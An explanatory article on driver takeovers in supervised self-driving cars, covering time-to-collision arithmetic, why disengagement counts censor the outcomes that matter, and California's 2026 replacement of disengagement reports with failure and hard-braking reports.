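# Driver takeover timing in supervised self-driving, and what disengagement data can and cannot show

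## What a disengagement is and how a takeover unfolds

In supervised self-driving, software steers, accelerates and brakes a car while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes control when the software makes a mistake. Tesla's Full Self-Driving and General Motors' Super Cruise work this way in cars the public can buy. Companies that plan to run driverless cars also put a person in the driver's seat while they develop the software.

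The timing of a takeover determines how much room remains to avoid a crash, and it limits what anyone can learn afterwards. If the driver takes over early, nobody finds out whether the software would have handled the situation. A late takeover may appear in the log as just another switch to manual driving, with no record of how close the car came to crashing.

### Supervising drivers and test drivers

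SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industries, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The level depends on the roles that the design gives the human and the system, regardless of what either does on a given trip. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car ahead. That person still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

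At Level 2 the system controls steering and speed together, and the human must watch the road throughout. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps a car in its lane and behind the vehicle ahead in slow freeway traffic while the driver stays ready to take control at any time. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on, though a Level 3 system may still prompt the human to take over. At Levels 4 and 5 the car must be able to reach a safe stop without help.

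The supervising driver of a Level 2 system is usually the car's owner, holds an ordinary licence and remains responsible for the driving. Supervising drivers need no particular reason to take over. According to the SAE roles set out in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver performs the entire task "whenever required or desired", and the system disengages immediately on request.

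A test driver works for a company whose cars are meant to eventually need no supervision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for the job on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The new text of the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a test driver to be an employee, contractor or designee of the manufacturer, to monitor both the road and the system, and to be able to take physical control at any time. Anyone convicted of drunk or drugged driving in the previous ten years is ineligible. The manufacturer must teach its test drivers what the software can and cannot do, and have them practice recovering from hazardous situations.

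California classifies a vehicle by what its maker designed it to do, so a supervised self-driving car and an autonomous test car are legally different, even though both have a person in the driver's seat and software at the controls. A test driver's presence does not change the classification. The supervising driver is just trying to get somewhere, while the test driver is producing evidence about the system, and each takeover changes that evidence. A company developing driverless passenger cars must normally complete at least 50,000 autonomous miles with test drivers, and give the DMV an assessment of the data, before it can apply to test with the driver's seat empty.

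### Terms

A *disengagement* is a logged switch from automated to manual driving, whatever caused it. A driver who presses the cancel button before a motorway exit causes one, even though nothing has gone wrong. California long used a narrower definition. In the edition of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that took effect in April 2022, a switch counted only if the technology had detected a failure or safety required the switch, so the motorway exit would not have counted. This distinction proved hard to apply. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), the department referred to overreporting of "routine, non-safety deactivations" and supported replacing disengagement reports altogether.

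A *takeover* is the human's act of resuming control, and it starts with the first pedal or steering input. A driver who brakes for a wobbling cyclist has begun a takeover, even if the car has not yet registered the change of mode. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared the driver's first input with the moment the system switched off in 6,206 takeovers from everyday driving with assistance systems. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act while the system was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects each carmaker's rule for when a press on the pedal switches the system off. When a driver cancels with a button instead, the disengagement comes before any pedal or steering input.

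*Intervention* is the broader term for any human input that changes what the automation is doing, whether or not it ends the automated mode. For example, a driver who lowers the set speed from 110 to 100 km/h in heavy rain has intervened, even though the system keeps driving.

An *override* is a driver input that overrules the automation. For example, if the car hesitates behind a parked van, the driver may press the accelerator to get it moving. In some cars the system resumes when the driver lifts their foot, while in others pressing the accelerator switches it off. For this reason, Wang and Zhou excluded the accelerator when they timed drivers' first inputs.

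A *takeover request* is a warning from the car that the driver should resume control, such as a chime and a flashing symbol when the lane markings vanish at roadworks. The equivalent term in SAE International's *Automated Driving* is "request to intervene". Researchers can measure the time from this warning to the driver's first input.

In a *silent failure*, the car gives no warning, so the driver must notice the error unaided. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and then drives through the thousandth. It argues that the driver will have long since stopped checking for stop signs by then, and that expecting an instant reaction is expecting something superhuman. The essay offers this argument about human attention as common sense, but it does identify a difficulty, because drivers get less practice at catching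 silent failures as the failures become rarer.

### From hazard to outcome

A takeover in response to a silent failure usually runs through these events:

1. A hazard appears, for instance a line of stationary cars beyond a bend.
2. The software errs or delays. It may have missed the cars altogether, or it may simply not have braked yet.
3. The human notices that the car is not slowing.
4. The human makes the first input. The time and distance still available at this instant are the *margin at takeover*.
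5. The car logs the disengagement.
6. The margin shrinks to its smallest value.
7. The car stops short, steers clear, or hits something.

Vehicle logs normally record the fourth and fifth events to a fraction of a second. The pedal and steering signals do not show when the human notices the problem. The software's delay is even harder to locate in time, because a system that has not braked yet produces the same signals as one that is never going to brake. A takeover makes it impossible to tell the two apart, because it ends the system's control before the system has either braked or failed to.

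Automatic emergency braking can also act near the end of the sequence. SAE International does not count it as driving automation because it intervenes briefly in dangerous situations rather than driving the car on a sustained basis. The car may therefore brake by itself after the driver has taken over, and in a near miss both the driver and the braking system may have helped avoid a crash.

The usual measure of the margin is *time to collision* (TTC), the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. It equals the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed, so a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 60 m away has a TTC of 3 seconds. TTC is defined only while the gap is closing, so two cars travelling at the same speed have no TTC, however close together they are.

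Wang and Zhou found that, in takeovers with braking, the average TTC curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the logged switch, when the human was already braking. This is partly because a driver needs time to build up pressure on the pedal. It is also because a braking car keeps closing the gap until it is no faster than the vehicle in front, and TTC starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to that vehicle exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap.

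### A worked example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) on a straight, level road towards a stopped vehicle. Its brakes reach full force instantly and can slow it at up to 7 m/s². To stop just before impact, the car must decelerate at its speed squared divided by twice the distance, *v*²/2*d*. From 80 m, that is 400/160, or 2.5 m/s². The table also shows what happens if the driver decides to brake at each distance but the brakes act one second later, after the car has covered another 20 m.

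| Distance | TTC | Braking at this distance | Deciding at this distance, braking one second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 4 s | 2.5 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² from 60 m |
| 60 m | 3 s | 3.3 m/s² | 5 m/s² from 40 m |
| 40 m | 2 s | 5 m/s² | impact at about 11 m/s |
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² | impact at about 16 m/s |
| 20 m | 1 s | impact at about 11 m/s | impact at 20 m/s |

The required braking increases slowly at first and then steeply. Going from 4 seconds to 3 adds 0.8 m/s², and going from 2 seconds to 1.5 adds twice that. In Wang and Zhou's cases of rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, the median peak deceleration after takeover was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of cases exceeded 5 m/s². A stop from 40 m therefore requires harder braking than most of those drivers used.

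TTC can fall even during a successful stop. With the same numbers, a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² from 40 m stops with about 11 m to spare. But TTC drops from 2 seconds to 1.8 during roughly the first second of braking, because only a deceleration above 10 m/s² would have made it rise at once.

Suppose that the software, left alone, would have started braking at a TTC of 2 seconds and stopped the car at 5 m/s². The stop would have been uncomfortable, but nobody would have been hurt. A driver who takes over at 3 seconds brakes at a mild 3.3 m/s² and never learns that the software would have stopped in time. The log records the same disengagement it would have recorded if the software had not detected the stopped vehicle. This is a *precautionary takeover*, one that comes before it is clear that the automation would have failed.

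A driver who waits until 1.5 seconds before impact finds out whether the software will brake. If it brakes at 2 seconds, the driver sees this and doesn't need to act. If it doesn't, the car has 30 m left and needs 6.7 of the available 7 m/s² to avoid a collision. Full braking would stop it about 1.4 m short of the stopped vehicle. This assumes that the driver takes only half a second after the 2-second mark to notice that the software hasn't braked and to apply the brakes. If that takes a full second, braking starts 20 m away and the car hits the vehicle at about 11 m/s (close to 40 km/h).

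In this example, a driver who takes one second to react cannot wait to see whether the software brakes and still be able to stop if it doesn't. At 7 m/s² the car needs 28.6 m to stop, and it travels another 20 m during the reaction, so the driver has to decide with about 49 m left, at a TTC of 2.4 seconds. The software would not have braked until 2 seconds. With a half-second reaction the deadline moves to just under 2 seconds, and a very alert driver could barely do both. Whether a driver can do both therefore depends on how quickly people react behind the wheel of a car that is driving itself, which researchers have measured on roads and in simulators.

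The conflict would ease if the software started braking lightly at 4 seconds, since the driver would then have an early sign that it had detected the obstacle. But the driver cannot count on such a sign, and in practice does not know when the software will brake. Wang and Zhou describe a similar case, in which a factory-fitted system kept the car at a nearly constant speed through most of its approach to a slower vehicle and began to slow it late, and then the driver took over and braked sharply. Two standard mathematical models of how drivers follow traffic, given the same measurements, would have started slowing sooner. That is a fair reason to call the system late, but it does not show whether the system would have stopped the car in time, because the driver took over before the outcome could be observed. Statisticians call this loss of an outcome censoring.

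## What a takeover prevents anyone from observing

Censoring is a routine problem in medical research. If a patient in a five-year trial moves abroad after two years, the researchers know that the patient lived for at least two years but know nothing about the other three. Standard methods can handle such gaps if the reason for leaving is unrelated to the patient's health. If patients drop out because they feel worse, those who stay are healthier than the original group, and a survival rate calculated from them is too high. Statisticians call this *informative censoring*, because the end of observation is itself evidence about the unobserved outcome.

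Takeovers cause informative censoring because drivers tend to act when something looks wrong. Wang and Zhou measured this in their road recordings. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, and used it to predict how fast an assisted car should be closing on the vehicle ahead. They expressed this as *looming*, the closing speed divided by the gap, or 1/TTC. For every 0.01 per second of looming above the prediction, the odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. That excess is small, roughly the difference between a TTC of 4 seconds and one of 3.85.

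The stretches of automated driving that end in a takeover are therefore more dangerous, on average, than the stretches that continue. Calculating the software's crash rate from the uninterrupted stretches leaves out the situations most likely to have produced a crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), a paper from Alphabet's driverless-car company, acknowledges that an event in a car with a trained operator may end differently than it would have with nobody in the driver's seat.

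Bail decisions create the same kind of gap. Courts use risk tools to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how detaining the defendant prevents anyone from observing these outcomes, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) shows that a model trained on such data estimates the wrong probability. For driving, we want to estimate P(*Y* | *X*), the probability that the software fails (*Y*) in a situation with recorded features *X*. The data yield only P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the probability of failure in such situations when the driver chose to leave the automation on (*D* = 1).

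### Four possible cases

Suppose a car meets a hazard, and the driver either takes over or does not. The software "copes" if, left alone, it would get through without a crash and without forcing anyone else to brake or swerve to prevent one.

| | Human takes over | Human does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Software would have coped** | Unneeded takeover. The log records a disengagement. | Ordinary driving. The log records no event. |
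| **Software would not have coped** | Needed takeover. The log records a disengagement. | Crash, or a lucky escape. Only the crash leaves a record. |

A disengagement log records how many times drivers took over, but not how many of those hazards the system would have handled on its own. When the driver doesn't take over, the log records the hazard only if there is a crash. The log therefore doesn't show the total number of hazards.

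*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats two of these cells as noise in the disengagement rate. Unneeded takeovers are false positives, which happen when a driver doubts that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or simply finds the ride uncomfortable. Lucky escapes are false negatives, dangerous situations that neither the car nor the driver recognised but that happened to have no consequences.

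Without further assumptions, the log can only put limits on the number of times the software would have failed. If there were 10 takeovers and no failures without a takeover, the true number could be anything from 0 to 10. Econometricians call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such results for cases in which the human decision-maker sees more than the record contains. A driver often does; for example, a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder may prompt a takeover without appearing in the vehicle's signals.

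To get a single value, the same paper needs two assumptions. The first is that, among situations with the same recorded features, the human's decision is unrelated to the outcome. In driving, this would mean that two approaches with identical speeds and gaps are equally dangerous, even if the driver took over in only one. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of situation has some chance of continuing without a takeover. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that overlap is an unreasonable assumption where human experts make the decisions, because in some cases they nearly always decide the same way. Drivers surely do so when a child is standing in the road.

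### How hazards drop out of the record

Suppose a van pulls out from the kerb in front of an assisted car. The driver waits, and the software brakes later than a careful person would but stops the car comfortably. Because the driver did not take over, the disengagement log has no record of the event, even though engineers might want to know that their software brakes late for vans.

If the software does not brake at all, a driver who waits for it to act may stop the car with only a metre to spare. In a disengagement count, this near-crash counts the same as a gentle press on the brake pedal four seconds before the hazard. A driver who repeatedly stops at the last moment may even record fewer disengagements than a careful colleague, because some hazards resolve themselves while the driver waits.

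If the driver instead brakes as soon as the van's indicator starts flashing, the takeover is precautionary, and engineers have to guess why the driver intervened. They will overlook any real defect if they assume the driver was nervous, but wrongly blaming a defect may lead them to spend weeks looking for it.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that disengagement data probably also under-represent the failures of individual sensors, because a failure may go unreported if another part of the system made up for it, or if nobody detected it and no crash followed. For example, a camera might miss a van that the radar picks up.

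### How the metric can improve while the software stays the same

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet of supervised cars meets 10 hazards in every 1,000 miles. Without a takeover, the software would resolve 6 of them late and fail to resolve the other 4. One group of drivers takes over early at every hazard. Another group takes over only when the software has clearly failed. The crash risk is 0.1% for an early takeover and 2% for a late one. The software's late recoveries never end in a crash.

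| Per 1,000 miles | Drivers act early | Drivers wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 10 | 10 |
| Hazards the software resolves itself | 0 | 6 |
| Logged disengagements | 10 | 4 |
| Miles per disengagement | 100 | 250 |
| Crash risk per takeover | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected crashes | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Miles per disengagement increase by a factor of 2.5, while expected crashes rise by a factor of 8, from one per 100,000 miles to one per 12,500. The software is the same in both columns, and the difference comes entirely from when the drivers take over.

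Waiting is not necessarily more dangerous. The patient drivers take over 4 times for every 10 takeovers by the cautious ones, so they would have fewer crashes if a late takeover were less than 2.5 times as risky as an early one, which here means a risk below 0.25%. Real drivers might manage this at low speed with hazards that develop slowly. It is unlikely at 72 km/h, as in the worked example of the stopped vehicle, because the car covers most of the remaining distance while the driver reacts.

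Miles per disengagement can rise even when the software gets worse. Suppose an update leaves the software able to resolve only 5 of the 10 hazards, but the cautious drivers have grown used to the car and started to wait before taking over. They now log 5 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The company can report that miles per disengagement have doubled from 100 to 200, although expected crashes have risen tenfold, to 0.1. Moving the fleet to roads with fewer hazards would also raise the figure without any change to the software.

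Zhao and colleagues expect this kind of drift in practice. They argue that better software probably makes drivers worse at catching its remaining errors, because they pay less attention and are less ready to believe that the car needs help. They conclude that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it gives companies an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety. A driver who knows that the employer publishes the rate has a reason to wait longer before taking over.

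*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) presents a public repository of reliability data, including two years of California disengagement records that Min and colleagues cleaned in 2022. The paper treats the disengagement rate as representative of the reliability of the AI in the cars. That would be defensible if drivers' readiness to act and the number of hazards per mile both stayed constant over the period, because then only the software could change the rate. The California data set consists of disengagement dates and mileage, so it can't be used to check either condition.

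Zhao and colleagues accept a narrower use of disengagement data. They had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's published data and found that the models could forecast future disengagements, which helps a company plan its road tests. They reject the same forecasts as evidence that a car is safe enough. Disengagements can fall overall even if some updates make the car worse, and the forecast that matters most for safety is the one for the version now on the road. If the latest update made the car worse, the forecast will stay too optimistic until failures start to appear.

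### What failure-free miles can prove

Counting crashes instead of disengagements avoids the ambiguity about why a driver took over. The standard analysis of how many miles this requires is ten years old. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. The simplest case assumes a car that never fails. If the car has a probability *R* of getting through any one mile without a failure, then the probability of *n* miles without one is *R*ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the car is at least that reliable, it must drive

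*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

miles with no failure. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, counting all motor vehicles. With 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years.

Allowing for some deaths makes the requirement much higher. Showing that cars are 20% safer than humans on fatalities, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More common events require far fewer miles. Showing that cars match the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles takes 1.6 million failure-free miles, and showing that they match the rate of 77 reported injuries takes 3.9 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety"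 on deaths and injuries and needed other methods alongside road testing.

Their calculation is about cars that drive themselves. They observed that test cars almost always carried a trained operator ready to take control, and that developers could analyse an incident afterwards to work out what the car would have done alone. If the software alone would crash at a rate *s* per mile, and the operator fails to prevent a share *m* of those crashes, the supervised car crashes at a rate of *s* × *m*, plus any crashes the operator causes. Failure-free supervised miles put an upper limit on this combined rate, but no useful limit on *s* unless *m* is known.

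Suppose a supervised fleet drives 275 million miles without a death. If the drivers would have prevented 99 of every 100 fatal crashes, that record is compatible with software that would kill 109 people per 100 million miles on its own, a hundred times the human rate. Now consider two hypothetical systems. The first would crash every 10,000 miles on its own, but its alert drivers prevent all but 1 in 1,000 of those crashes. The second would crash every million miles, and its complacent drivers fail to prevent 1 in 10. Both supervised fleets crash once per 10 million miles, but without drivers the first would crash a hundred times as often as the second.

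A company also cannot estimate *m* once and keep dividing by that estimate. If Zhao and colleagues are right about complacency, *m* grows as *s* shrinks, so the company would have to measure it again after each major update. The share also depends on the driver, so a figure for trained test drivers does not apply to owners.

The combined rate for driver and software is still worth knowing, because the owner of a supervised car relies on both. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that any safety case for such a car must cover the driver and the interface as well as the software. It cites Tesla's claim of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving engaged, against a US average of about 0.7 million. That is roughly seven times as far, but 1.7 times as far when compared with Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. The paper calls the figures indicative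 at best until Tesla adjusts for who uses the system and where. Perfectly adjusted figures would still measure Tesla's software and its customers together.

Since 2016, cars with nobody in the driver's seat have driven enough miles for a direct comparison with human drivers on the more common outcomes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies of Waymo by Kusano and colleagues. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below it. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. No driver could take over during these miles, so takeovers did not hide any outcomes. Detecting differences this large also takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% difference in Kalra and Paddock's example. However, 56.7 million miles is too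 few to compare death rates, since human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. The results apply only to Waymo's software on the roads where Waymo runs it, not to another company's supervised system.

### Records that would narrow the gap

The margin at takeover is the most obvious addition to a disengagement log. In the invented example, it would show that the cautious drivers took over with several seconds to spare and the patient ones at the last moment, so readers would not mistake the fall from 10 disengagements to 4 for progress. The margin shows how much risk the drivers took by waiting to see what the software would do, but not whether the software would have handled the situation.

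A company would also need to look at hazards that did not lead to a takeover. This requires a definition of a hazard that does not depend on the driver's reaction, such as any approach in which the TTC falls below a set value. For each takeover that occurred while the car was closing on another vehicle, Wang and Zhou looked in the same drive for up to two similar approaches with no disengagement within a minute, which gave them 1,268 approaches for comparison. They could then identify which conditions make a takeover more likely. They could not estimate how often drivers take over, because they chose how many approaches without a takeover to include. Estimating that frequency would require continuous recordings of whole drives.

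*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* suggests counting other warning signs, including near misses, harsh braking, and late manoeuvres that force other road users to react. These can reveal a late recovery by the software or a lucky escape, neither of which appears in a disengagement count.

A camera on the driver's face would help explain why a driver did or did not take over. A driver who watches the van for two seconds and leaves the automation on has judged that the car will cope. One who is looking at a phone has made no judgement, so the same uneventful outcome is not evidence of that driver's trust in the software. Among late takeovers, the camera would also distinguish drivers who chose to wait from those who noticed late. A company could reduce deliberate delays by changing its instructions, but it would need better attention monitoring to reduce delays caused by noticing late.

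Comparing drivers can recover some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that similar cases often reach different decision-makers more or less at random, so an outcome that one decision-maker prevents us from seeing might have been observed under another. A company could imitate this by randomly assigning test drivers to routes. Suppose a cautious group logs 10 takeovers per 1,000 miles and a patient group logs 4 on the same roads. The software must then be able to resolve about 6 of the 10 hazards that made the cautious group take over. The method works less well with car owners because they choose their own roads, and the patient ones may drive in easier places.

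The comparison can show only what happens before the most patient driver takes over, and in the example, getting that information results in extra crashes. When every driver takes over, as with the child in the road, the outcome remains unobserved no matter how many drivers take part. A developer then has to use a test track with a dummy or estimate the outcome in simulation.

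## Counts of disengagements in official reports and volunteer logs

Until 2026 the best-known counts of disengagements came from California, where companies testing autonomous cars had to report them every year. California's rules do not cover supervised systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), so public figures for those come from volunteers and outside testers.

### California's annual reports

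California's 2018 regulations required each company with a testing permit to report each year how many miles its cars drove in autonomous mode, and when and why that mode disengaged, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing. In the last reporting year, which ended on November 30, 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles, 4.192 million of them with nobody in the driver's seat. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes the reported incidents as cases in which a safety driver took control because of "technical failure or other concerns".

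The regulation counted a switch to manual driving only after a detected failure or when safety required it. For a driverless car, it counted a deactivation when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. A detected failure leaves a trace in the software, but whether safety required a takeover is a judgement, which each company made about its own product.

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take over 100 times because something looks wrong. The first company reports all 100 takeovers. Engineers at the second review the recordings, decide that only 20 of the takeovers were necessary for safety, and report those. The first company publishes 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second publishes 5,000, and both can claim to have followed the definition.

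Even the California DMV has described the old requirement inconsistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says the requirement covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that read it this broadly would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the definition.

Because the reports gave both miles and disengagements, journalists ranked the companies every year by miles per disengagement, and many readers took the ranking as a measure of the technology. But the companies chose where to test, so a fleet on wide suburban roads could outrank one with better software in central San Francisco. A company could also rank higher if its drivers waited longer before taking over, as in the invented fleet described earlier.

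The ranking also left out cars in commercial service, because a company with a deployment permit did not have to report disengagements for them. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. That is about 22 million a year, more than twice the test mileage of all companies combined in the last reporting year.

### The companies' objections

In April 2025 the DMV proposed keeping disengagement reports and making them monthly. The industry opposed this. Companies argued that test drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, so a disengagement is weak evidence that the system failed. Volkswagen's American subsidiary suggested counting harsh braking, system failures and traffic violations instead. Waymo estimated that the proposed rules as a whole would cost tens of millions of dollars over the first two years, partly because of the monthly disengagement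 reports.

Waymo also proposed an alternative for experienced companies, which would compare their rates of airbag deployments, injury crashes and police-reported crashes with those of human drivers. For driverless cars, this would avoid the censoring problem. The DMV declined because only large fleets drive enough miles for a reliable comparison and because it wants to spot problems in near real time.

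The objection about fleet size is sound. A company must normally drive 50,000 miles before it applies for driverless testing. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, an average human driver would have about 0.1 reported crashes over that distance. A crash-free record is therefore almost no evidence of safety, even before allowing for the crashes that test drivers prevent.

The DMV accepted the companies' criticism of disengagement reports and dropped them, saying they gave no "meaningful safety insights". There is still a case for the old reports, which were public and covered small companies whose crash records are too short for comparison. Zhao and colleagues also found that past disengagements can help forecast future ones, so a sudden rise in one company's count would at least have given the DMV a reason to ask questions. The DMV could also have kept the count and required companies to report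 the margin at each takeover.

### The reports that replaced them

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the rules that the department approved on April 28, 2026. Companies that test self-driving vehicles must now submit four kinds of data in addition to crash reports.

| Report | Which test cars | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Cars with a test driver | Each takeover in response to a system failure |
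| Immobilisations | Cars with no driver | Each stop in a live traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on site or remotely |
| Hard braking | Both | Each time the automated system's braking meets a set threshold |
| Miles | Both | Each car's miles in autonomous mode |

All four duties begin 120 days after the regulations take effect. If the regulations took effect on April 28, the day they were approved, the duties began on August 26, 2026, and the system-failure reports for September, the first full month, are due on October 15. In that case, no rule appears to require regular reports of takeovers from December 1, 2025, after the last annual reporting year ended, until late August 2026. The rules may change again. The law firm Covington notes that the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action and that state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn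 the rules.

### The hard-braking test

A company must report braking by the automated system if the car slows by at least 3 m/s (about 11 km/h) while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds. The rule applies only on public roads with a posted speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or higher. Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second slows the car by only 2.5 m/s, so braking that barely meets the deceleration and duration minimums does not meet the 3 m/s minimum. Braking at 6 m/s² for half a second is just enough.

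The company must also report what kind of object the system detected, if any, and the distance and closing speed when the system triggered the braking. The DMV can use the distance and speed to calculate the time to collision and see how late the software reacted, which it cannot learn from a count of disengagements.

Unnecessary hard braking is a hazard because the car behind may not stop in time. The California State Assembly paper cites a study in which 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also describes a federal investigation of inappropriate hard braking by vehicles from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. The investigation ended in 2024 after a software recall.

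Waymo had asked for a much higher threshold of 8 m/s², with a speed drop of 7 mph (3.1 m/s) within one second. It estimated that its proposal, which also included the 35 mph limit, could cut reports by more than 98%, and argued that braking is itself a safety measure. The DMV adopted the 35 mph limit but set the threshold at 5 m/s², which still excludes some late braking. In the earlier worked example, the software stopped the car from 40 m at exactly 5 m/s², and the company would not have to report that stop.

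The rule also does not cover hard braking by the test driver. If the software does nothing and the driver stops the car from 30 m at 6.7 m/s², the company has no braking event to report, even though this car came much closer to a crash. Volkswagen asked how to measure an event in which both the system and the human brake. The DMV restated the threshold without answering.

### Bad decisions and precautionary takeovers

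If the driver's last-moment stop from 30 m were reported at all, it would have to be in the system-failure report. The regulation defines a system failure as a malfunction in the automated driving system or another part of the vehicle that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis". This includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

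In October 2021, small rounding errors caused a diagnostic function in a Pony.ai test car to wrongly flag a mismatch in the car's location data. The driving system shut itself off, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. If a test driver had been aboard and had steered away in time, the company would clearly have had a system failure to report under the new rules.

A test driver may have to brake because the software misjudges a gap and turns left in front of an oncoming car, even though every sensor and computer works. A company could reasonably leave this takeover out of its report, because nothing broke and a single bad decision does not prevent the system from driving on a sustained basis.

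The broader reading has some support, but the narrower one fits the text better. Software that misjudges gaps does not drive reliably, and the company must describe each failure using categories that include software issues, the actions of other road users, weather and construction. Several of these fit a difficult traffic situation better than a broken part. The DMV also wrote that the reports should reflect "actual performance issues". But the categories apply only to events that meet the definition, and the definition starts with a malfunction. Unless the DMV issues guidance, two companies may again report different numbers for the same driving.

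The department's reply to Volkswagen adds another uncertainty. It linked system-failure reports to Level 3 systems and immobilisation reports to Levels 4 and 5, but the adopted text has no such limit and covers every company with a permit to test with a driver. If companies followed the reply rather than the adopted text, takeovers in a Level 4 robotaxi being tested with a driver would appear in neither report, because only a driverless car can have an immobilisation.

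Precautionary takeovers are not counted under either reading. According to the California DMV's explanation, a takeover counts only if the driver responded to a system failure, and the data should not reflect "conservative safety practices". The driver in the earlier example who brakes when the van's indicator starts flashing is not responding to a failure, so the company has no disengagement to report, even if the software had a serious defect.

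One clause requires companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how an event would have ended. So a company cannot omit a known failure just because a simulation ended without a crash. But the clause does not require the company to replay a precautionary takeover in simulation to check for a hidden failure.

The change does remove the companies' incentive to prefer drivers who wait to take over. Early takeovers no longer affect the reported numbers, so test drivers can take over as soon as they have doubts.

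As a result, nobody outside the company knows the total number of takeovers. A company that reports two system failures in a month may have had two takeovers or two hundred, and the DMV cannot tell how many the company classed as precautionary. For a reported failure, the DMV can demand up to 30 seconds of earlier sensor data, including distances, relative speeds and the system's braking commands. That would be enough to calculate the margin at takeover, but the DMV would first have to learn about any takeover that went unreported.

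### Volunteer counts of Tesla's software

The FSD Community Tracker is a website that collects disengagements logged by Tesla owners. Whether a takeover counts as a disengagement depends on the reason for it, not on the switch to manual driving. Under the site's 2024 definition, braking counts if the car slows too late or moves forward unsafely, and steering counts if the car drifts out of its lane. Pressing the accelerator counts only if the car brakes heavily for no reason and the driver needs to avoid being hit from behind. A light tap to get the car moving is classed as an intervention instead.

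A *critical disengagement* is one that someone judges necessary to avoid a crash or a serious violation, though each source has its own definition. The tracker's definition covers disengagements to prevent an accident, running a red light or stop sign, driving on the wrong side of the road, or other unsafe actions. Disengagements because the car chose the wrong lane or was discourteous to other drivers are non-critical. The owners apply these definitions themselves, on whatever roads they drive.

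Roth extracted the site's data in a 2026 blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. Owners logged 208 miles per critical disengagement with software version 11.4.4, 209 with 12.6.4 and 395 with 13.2.9. The figure for version 14 as a whole was about 1,950 miles in June 2026. These volunteers were mostly motivated, experienced users in North America, and Roth found records for only 387 of them across all versions.

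Miles per critical disengagement can change sharply after a new release. *Tesla's FSD Safety Metrics Sharply Deteriorating, Says Analyst* reports a claim by Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research that the city figure fell from 4,109 in October 2025, with version 14.1, to 809 after version 14.2. Roth gives a higher peak of 9,300 city miles for 14.1 and attributes it to a handful of early users.

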